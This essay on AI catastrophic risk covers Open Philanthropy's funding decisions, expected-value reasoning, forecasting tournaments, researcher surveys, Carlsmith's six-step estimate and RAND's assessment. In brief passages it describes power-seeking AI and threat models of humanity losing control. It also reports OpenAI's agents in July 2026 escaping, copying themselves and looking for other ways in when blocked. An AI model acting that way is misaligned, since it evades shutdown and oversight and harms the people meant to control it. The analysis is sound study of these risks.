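GiveWell published its doubts alongside the argument. Nobody knew when such systems would arrive or how fast they would improve. Greater intelligence might bring less power than the comparison with evolution implies, and advanced AI might not act as an agent at all.

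This last point was Karnofsky's main objection in 2012, when he argued that advanced AI might work as a tool that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains why he came to give the objection less weight. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. Developers have since built many agents, so there is now little doubt that AI can be more than a tool. It is still uncertain whether an agent would pursue one goal across every area of life, as the paperclip maker does.

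### The search for counter-arguments

GiveWell made "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk. It contacted senior computer scientists, sent people to the 2015 conference and read the published criticism. It treated an online discussion on Edge.org, *The Myth of AI*, as broadly representative of the critics, and found their arguments largely unconvincing. Many were objections to the idea of conscious machines with hostile feelings, but the case for preparing is about a system that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective.

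That criticism is fair, but the critics had to meet a high standard. GiveWell wanted reasons to think the risk was not worth preparing for, and an argument that it was merely unlikely would not have been enough.

GiveWell's reading of the open letter was weaker. It reasoned that if the signatories were worried about losing control of AI, the danger deserved to be taken more seriously. If they weren't, signing without saying so showed that well-placed people had not examined the question, which was also a reason for concern. But evidence that would support a conclusion whichever way it turned out cannot be strong evidence for it. GiveWell could reply that the second possibility supports funding research, even though it doesn't make the danger more likely.

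This question mattered a lot to Karnofsky, according to Open Philanthropy's account. For years he had assumed that computer scientists had good arguments against the worry and weren't bothering to make them. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But Stuart Russell publicly agreed that there was a problem, and friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He concluded that the unspoken arguments did not exist, because no academic field was responsible for the question.

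### The 2016 decision

In 2016 Karnofsky made AI a major priority for the year. GiveWell's announcement, which he wrote, divides the dangers into three groups:

- Misuse means that authoritarian governments, terrorists or others seeking power use AI, or technologies that AI helps to develop, to do enormous harm.
- Accidents happen when a capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, or fails when its circumstances change.
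- Other risks come from the widespread use of AI without any particular accident or misuse, such as the loss of jobs to automation.

He gave the last group less attention because he expected its effects to develop gradually, to be less extreme and to attract help from others. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, and thought the dangers did not apply to the systems of 2016.

Karnofsky's rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", since he expected people to take precautions. He thought it might still be likely enough to matter a great deal, given the stakes. He called the importance of accidents highly debatable and noted very large differences of opinion among the people he talked to. He could imagine changing his own view within a year or two.

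To test his views, the organisation asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it didn't know well and had held 25 by the time of the announcement. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample was probably less sceptical than the field as a whole.

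Karnofsky committed more senior staff time to AI than to any other area, though not necessarily more money, because few projects were ready to fund.

### How the expected-value argument works

The reasoning behind the decision uses expected value, which multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability. The following figures are invented to illustrate it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and a 2% chance that it then causes an accident that kills all 8 billion people. The overall chance of the accident is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. A research programme costing $100 million would remove one-hundredth of that risk, so it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing the accident. Its expected benefit is 8 billion ÷ 50,000 = 160,000 lives. If the same money spent on a health programme would certainly save 20,000 lives, the research looks eight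 times as good.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected lives saved by the research |
|---|---|
| None | 160,000 |
| The chance of an accident is 0.2%, not 2% | 16,000 |
| The programme removes a thousandth of the risk, not a hundredth | 16,000 |
| The programme is as likely to add that much risk as to remove it | 0 |

Either of the two middle changes alone puts the health programme ahead, and nobody could measure either number in 2016. Even with the first row's numbers, the research would almost certainly save no one.

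The last row is a real possibility, because Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. In 2017 the organisation gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, a $30 million grant. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme at the time, described this in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) as an active partnership to improve how transformative AI turned out. OpenAI later became one of the companies racing to build the technology, and it is hard to say whether the grant made the world safer.

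### Tiny probabilities and future people

The calculation gets stranger if it includes future people. Suppose extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, another invented number. A programme with a one in a hundred billion chance of preventing extinction would then save 100,000 lives in expectation, five times as many as the health programme. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a hundred billion from zero, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster could use this argument to claim the whole budget. Philosophers and AI researchers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

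Bostrom had argued in a short essay that anyone who wants to do the most good should concentrate on reducing existential risk. Karnofsky rejected arguments of this kind, which he at first thought were the main reason people supported Yudkowsky's institute. When he tried them on his friends, the friends tended to find them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

Open Philanthropy's document records two replies. The people Karnofsky came to respect did not rely on tiny probabilities, and generally argued that the key scenarios had at least a 1% or 10% chance. He himself forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He also continued to reject the claim that donors who care about future generations can't rationally give to ordinary health charities.

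The first reply works for the arrival of powerful AI, but a donor also needs to know the chance of an accident and the chance that a grant would prevent it. The chance that a grant would prevent an accident may be tiny even if the other two probabilities aren't. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide a national election, and many people still think voting is reasonable. But electoral rules determine how votes affect the result, whereas nobody knows how a given research grant affects the chance of an AI accident.

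The example also shows that the case doesn't have to depend on future people, because its figure of 160,000 lives counts only people alive today. Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still support the work if they think an accident is likely enough. Giving future generations great weight is a reason to support it even at much lower odds.

Dewey admitted that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future to see which grants help, so he proposed tracking the growth and quality of the research field instead. This is at least measurable, but a larger field doesn't prove that the risk has fallen.

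### Ties to the people making the argument

GiveWell's announcement listed the danger that the organisation was in an "echo chamber", in which its technical advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforced its views. Effective altruism encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of the first people to worry about AI belonged to the movement. Karnofsky shared a house with a colleague who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He thought his changing social circle had influenced him, but only a little. His history supports this, since he had known many of these people since 2007 and had rejected their argument about AI for years.

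Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

The organisation also has financial ties to AI. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million at the time of the article. They moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 to direct any large return to charity and, in Tuna's words, "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI. In October 2026 the funder promised some of the future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments to buy mosquito nets, according to Against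 Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

Nobody gets richer from the profits because they are given away, but the funder will still have more to spend if AI companies do well. It isn't obvious which way this would bias its judgement, because warnings about extremely powerful AI might encourage regulation that hurts Anthropic, or they might advertise its products.

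The more practical problem is that one funder pays for much of the evidence. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists grants of $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and compares forecasts, and more than $70 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents. Cotra and Davidson both made their forecasts while working for the funder. Agreement among these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be, though this doesn't make the results wrong, and both forecasters published their methods for others to criticise.

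### Whether AI risk is still neglected

In 2014 Berger knew of no catastrophic risk, apart from climate change and nuclear weapons, to which donors gave more than single-digit millions of dollars a year. In 2017 Dewey still said that neglectedness "looks really high". Coefficient Giving's spending alone has since made that comparison obsolete.

| Year | AI safety, security and training of new people | Biosecurity |
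|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by about September |

AI now receives more than five times as much as biosecurity, which ranked first in 2014. Other donors have also committed money. In March 2026 the foundation that owns part of OpenAI planned to give at least $1 billion during the year, and it had earlier pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Much of that money will go to medicine and community projects, so safety will receive only part of it.

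The funder replies that the work to be done has grown faster than the field. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new organisations, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Tuna compares safety spending with the hundreds of billions of dollars going into making AI more capable. Safety spending is still small by that standard, but the comparison favours the funder's case, since the cost of making a technology safe needn't rise in line with the cost of building it. The funder also says staff time now limits its work more than anything else. If so, a new donor with money but no expertise would add much less than in 2016.

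Its other positions have changed too. In 2015 it thought calling for regulation of AI would be premature. It has since hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and Forbes India reports that its grants support policy advocacy and lobbying. In 2016 Karnofsky argued that there was a 10% chance of transformative AI within two decades. The funder now plans for the possibility that it will arrive within the next few years.

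The funder also supports causes other than catastrophic risks. Reid puts its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations, mostly in global health, at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. About $1 billion of that is for 2026, roughly the same as its AI safety grants. Dividing the money this way is a sensible response to an argument whose main numbers nobody can measure. A funder that took the largest expected value literally would not do this.

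The next large source of funding may be AI itself. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic's listing has since broken records, and the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Only some of this money would go to AI safety. A consultant quoted in Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, written before Anthropic's listing, had seen no hard evidence of billions being committed to big problems. Stan also points out that the outside groups that investigate AI companies would increasingly depend for funding on how much those companies are worth. A fall in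 AI share prices could cut that funding just as the companies came under pressure to spend less on safety.

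## Probabilities of catastrophe from experts and forecasters

A donor who reasons from expected value needs a probability that powerful AI will cause a catastrophe, but published estimates vary widely. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the organisers of a large forecasting tournament to write up its AI results, lists estimates of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster over roughly the next century. They range from 0.0005% to 10%, a 20,000-fold difference.

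### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, where they predicted things such as foreign election results or the price of gold no more than about two years ahead. The other participants were experts on particular dangers, including about 30 on AI.

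Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed one of the organisers about the procedure, which had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and then revised them.
3. The organisers merged these groups into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
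4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. They could earn between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how active and accurate they were, and there were prizes for good explanations.

The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate forecasts, but a bonus in 2100 would not motivate anyone, and nobody could collect one after human extinction. For the distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers rewarded people for predicting those groups' forecasts accurately. They hoped that people who did this well had understood the arguments and would also be good at forecasting the event. Some evidence supports this over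 short periods, but none does over 80 years.

The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza would not have met this definition. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. An AI that permanently took control of the world but killed nobody would count as neither, although this outcome fits most definitions of existential risk.

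| AI causes | Forecasters (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. So the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk, and the two groups agreed where they could count past events in the historical record.

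Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074%). Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts suggests they expected roughly one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in six AI catastrophes to cause extinction. For AI experts, the AI figure is one in four. Both groups seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would be unusually hard to survive, and they disagreed mainly about how likely one was. This fits the idea that an AI system, unlike a bomb, could keep choosing harmful actions after the first disaster.

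Even so, many teams thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others answered that an AI might, without hunting anybody, use up resources people need to survive or change the environment for its own purposes.

Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters and how they would assign 100 new researchers. When the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have thought AI was the smaller problem but had received too little money so far.

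### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views" in the debate, even though participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant kept wanting to set up calls. According to figures quoted in the same discussion, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

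About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend months discussing it, so these experts probably worried more than colleagues who did not take part.

Superforecasters could also have been too confident in their own group. The people who scored best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks of extinction by AI, 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. These results give the sceptics limited support. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years. The top fifth of AI experts was just five people.

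Disagreement about when AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what powerful AI would do, or what people would do about it. Some thought nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems because the danger would be obvious, while others thought people would do so anyway because it would be much more efficient.

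### Looking for evidence that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute then held a more intensive discussion with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Those in the "concerned" group were all domain experts, and most of the "skeptical" group were superforecasters. Each participant spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project. The concerned group initially gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

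Little of even that small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the two sides understood each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. Learning the answer to the best one they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

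One crux was whether an independent organisation such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That finding would have changed the concerned group's estimate more than anything else. It would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question. OpenAI's agents did part of this in July 2026, though OpenAI could still switch them off.

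The concerned group and the sceptics agreed on more than one might expect from their other estimates. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement was about timing.

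Some of the jump in the sceptics' estimates from 0.12% to 30% must come from a broader definition of catastrophe. The question about the next 1,000 years covered extinction and also any case in which AI, through misuse or misalignment, halved the population and greatly reduced well-being. Even so, 30% is surprisingly high for a group described as sceptics, and it means that few of them were relying on AI being safe indefinitely.

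Open Philanthropy, which had ranked AI first in 2016, awarded the institute a $75,000 prize and called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had not funded the tournament but later recommended $6.3 million for the institute's research.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than a tournament but require much less work from each. Katja Grace has led AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organization's *FAQ*. The 2024 results had not come out when she wrote that page. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues.

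Newspapers reported that these researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median answer to a question about extinction "or similar", so it isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 3%. AI Impacts also asked about the danger in four ways, and DailyAI reports that the share of people who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version. Since more than half gave at least 10% in one version, its median was at least twice the 5% in the headlines.

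The choice of average matters as well. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 19.2% because the 70% answer pulls it up. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. A reader who saw only these two averages would not know that two of the five see almost no danger.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the headline figure of 5%. Only 17% of the researchers invited in 2022 replied, so worried people may be overrepresented. The bias could also run the other way if people who dismiss the risk were more likely to reply. Publishing good research in a field such as image recognition also doesn't show that someone can predict humanity's future.

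But the survey is evidence that the effective altruists among the tournament's experts were not the whole reason for the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Its respondents qualified by publishing AI research and did not have to commit months to a project about extinction. They still gave a median close to the tournament experts' figure and well above the superforecasters'.

The 5% figure goes back to at least 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford about superintelligent AI. The median estimates were a 5% chance that it would kill a billion people by 2100 and a 5% chance that it would cause extinction. AI changed greatly over the next 15 years, but the median barely changed. Perhaps people say 5% when they mean that something is unlikely but worth worrying about.

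People may also copy the 5% figure from one another. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. The superforecasters saw the same list and settled on a much lower number, so seeing it didn't compel people to answer 5%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

One of those estimates came from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He considered AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand what power would let them do. He divided the route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

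| Step | Carlsmith | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 92% | 70% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 46% | 35% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
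| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 46% | 35% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **10%** | **2.5%** |

Multiplying the first four of his numbers gives 13.5%, his estimate of the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by AI systems with faulty objectives. Multiplying by the last two gives 5.1%. The other two columns use invented numbers to show how sensitive the result is. Raising five of the probabilities by up to 12 percentage points each doubles the result, and lowering them by similar amounts halves it.

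Carlsmith later raised his estimate. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the new figure as more than 10% and notes that reviewers who used his six steps reached different probabilities.

Some people think that multiplying the probabilities of six steps makes the final estimate too low. To judge the fifth step, for example, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build, companies have used dangerous ones anyway, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. Someone who doesn't make that effort will judge the step from today's world, where things are going better, and give too low a probability. Cautious people also avoid answers near 100%. If they give each step 80%, the total is only 26%, even if every step was nearly certain.

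A chain of steps also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's, for instance, leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do harm. If there were five independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

The bias can also make estimates too high. To reach one in a million by multiplying six steps, a sceptic has to give each step an average of 10%. Most people would feel unreasonable writing down 10% six times, so they may choose higher numbers and arrive at a total they don't believe. A trillion-dollar disaster might also frighten governments into acting, which would make the fifth step less likely than it looks.

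A deeper problem is that each of the six numbers is a judgement with no record of similar cases behind it, so the total is still a guess. Splitting the estimate into six steps does show where people disagree. Someone who accepts every number except the third, because they think safe systems will be easy to build, can change it to 2% and get a total of about 0.26%. Critics can then argue about that step, which is more productive than comparing 5% with 0.26%.

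### How the form of the question changes the answer

People are bad at estimating small probabilities. The tournament's organisers put similar questions to several hundred members of the public recruited online, whose median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The organisers then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked them again. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

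Examples can help people estimate small probabilities. In the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting in the United States was less than one in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, which is closer to the correct figure of around one in 50,000.

But examples can also influence the answers. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the new lowest number, perhaps meaning only "extremely unlikely". Percentages can push estimates up instead, because people mostly see them used when the answer is between 5% and 95%. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

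As of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. They are more used to probabilities and many already had firm views, so the effect would probably be much smaller for them. Even if it were a thousand times smaller, 600 instead of 600,000, it would still be large enough to matter.

### How the early questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that the organisers could check by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more.

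| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
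| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all depended on language models improving faster than expected. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. On a typical question, the experts gave the actual outcome about three times the probability that superforecasters did, which is a real but modest advantage.

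The experts were also too optimistic about other technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Experts may expect more progress in everything, which would explain why they looked better on AI and worse on climate technology.

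Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's answer, which is a reason to prefer group medians to the opinion of any one famous researcher.

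Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. This is the most important result for anyone deciding whose extinction forecasts to trust.

The superforecasters' mistake about the pace of AI should still raise their estimate of the risk. By their own answers, the chance of extinction by 2100 rises to about 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. A superforecaster who now expects powerful AI much sooner has reason to raise their estimate at least part of the way to 1%. The early results don't give a similar reason to raise it to the experts' 6%, because a test of mathematics doesn't measure whether a powerful system would harm anyone.

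Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* also points out that humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to show whether 3% or 0.4% had been the better forecast. Someone who had considered the two equally likely to be right would then give the lower one a 50.7% chance. The outcome of a single unprecedented event can refute a forecast of 0% or 100%, but hardly any forecast in between.

These estimates are most useful as a record of what people believe and why they differ. They give some support to the view that informed people don't dismiss extinction from AI, since even the superforecasters thought it more likely than extinction from nuclear war. They can't support a calculation whose conclusion depends on whether the probability is 3% or 0.4%.

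### Smaller disasters and coding errors

Forecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how likely a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 thought it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The death threshold is low enough that a single plane crash could pass it, while the damage threshold is about 18 times Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage.

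None of these estimates isolates accidents caused by coding errors. The tournament's question was whether AI would cause extinction, and its teams discussed biological weapons and nuclear war as well as systems that escape control. AI Impacts asked about advanced AI in general. Carlsmith's estimate comes closest. Its third and fourth steps concern systems that seek power "because of problems with their objectives", but those problems would include a reward that leaves something out as well as a coding error such as a reversed sign.

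Converting his 5% to a figure for coding errors requires knowing the share of catastrophes that programming mistakes would cause. If that share were one in 100, the chance would be 1 in 2,000, and if it were one in 10,000, the chance would be 1 in 200,000. Nobody has published a serious estimate of the share. The only figures directly about a coding error are guesses from the online discussion of OpenAI's reversed sign.

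## How governments and scientific bodies have classed the risk

The US government's assessment of catastrophic risks gives no probability for AI. Congress ordered the assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, describes as a bipartisan law. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared AI with asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They took the act's term "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

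### What US law counts as catastrophic

The act defines three terms:

- Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".
- Existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.
- A catastrophic incident is a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations or severe disruption in an area.

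None of these contains a number, whereas the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at the death of 10% of humanity. The threshold for a catastrophic incident is far lower. A severe hurricane or a blackout across several states could meet it, though neither would set back civilisation.

A catastrophic incident can be "any natural or man-made disaster", so intent doesn't matter, and a coding mistake would count the same as a terrorist attack that did equal damage. Willis and colleagues set out to study both intentional and accidental threats from AI.

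US law counts only human extinction as existential risk. Bostrom's definition is broader and also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction also uses a broader definition than the US, one that includes an "irreversible end of development". Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that people often confuse: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over the future. Carlsmith's estimate covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

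### Why RAND gave no probability for AI

Willis and colleagues had two reasons for not building their assessment around probabilities. One was a lack of evidence. Supervolcanoes have erupted, though rarely and long ago, but AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count. When data is lacking, researchers often ask experts for estimates in a structured way. Willis and colleagues thought this would probably be inadequate for such a new risk, and they expected to have low confidence in any probability estimate for the foreseeable future, whatever its source.

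Their other reason was that the six hazards work so differently that ranking them by one number would hide more than it revealed. They asked the same questions about each hazard instead: how it could lead to catastrophe, what the consequences would be, whether the risk would change over the next decade, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was. They sorted the consequences into four categories:

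- deaths, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more"
- damage to the natural systems that people depend on
- disruption of the economy and government
- loss of human capability, which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings

The last two categories allow a disaster to count even if it kills comparatively few people. For example, permanent disempowerment would score zero for deaths but very high for lost capability.

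They drew their answers from published, unclassified research found through keyword searches, so the assessment can be no better than the literature on AI was in 2024. They also warn against reading "low confidence" as "low probability". Low confidence means that the current account of a process could easily change, in either direction.

Because RAND gives no probabilities, it doesn't help a funder who wants to compare AI with pandemics by expected value, as in the calculations behind Open Philanthropy's decision. But an invented number would only have made that comparison look more reliable than it is.

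### The six hazards side by side

| Hazard | Main consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises society, may leave people disempowered | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation from an object about 3 km wide, possibly extinction | About once in 10 million years for that size | Geological record and astronomy |
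| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Climate change | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for tipping points |
| Pandemics | Mass illness and death, social disruption | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
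| Supervolcanoes | Damaged ecosystems, then deaths and social instability | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, unclear what they do globally |

The volcano figure works out to a little under 0.7% per century, which fits Berger's 2014 estimate of less than 1%. Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was good enough to call a catastrophe very unlikely only for asteroids and volcanoes. They thought nobody could reliably assess the chance of a global catastrophe or extinction from the other four hazards.

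Nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, has no usable probability estimate. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and estimates of the chance of nuclear war still cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The two risks differ more in how well researchers understand the consequences. Physicists can calculate what a bomb of a given size does to a city, but no one can do the equivalent for a misaligned AI system, because the harm depends on what the system controls and what it does next.

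Willis and colleagues expect global catastrophic risk as a whole to rise over the next decade. In their summary, they say AI is too uncertain to determine how much its risk will change, but in a later table they mark that risk as "increasing". They explain more fully that the trend is upward but its pace and limits are deeply uncertain.

### AI as an amplifier

Unlike an asteroid or a virus, AI has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect", so Willis and colleagues treat it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". For example, relying too much on AI could make nuclear war more likely. AI could also help someone create a pathogen, or a misaligned system could use so much energy and material that it worsened climate change.

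Scientists advising on disaster policy had reached a similar view a year earlier. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) started from a list of 302 hazards that the council had drawn up with the United Nations. It identified 10 that could escalate into a global catastrophe, based on a literature review, a survey and consultations with experts. The council classed AI separately from these 10, alongside climate change, as a process that can create, change or worsen hazards.

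Both bodies therefore put AI in a different class from most hazards, as an amplifier that makes familiar disasters more likely. Climate change does that too. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about a system that chooses harmful actions for itself. Such a system can look for another way in when someone blocks it, as OpenAI's agents in effect did in July 2026. RAND's diagram partly allows for this by showing "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks.

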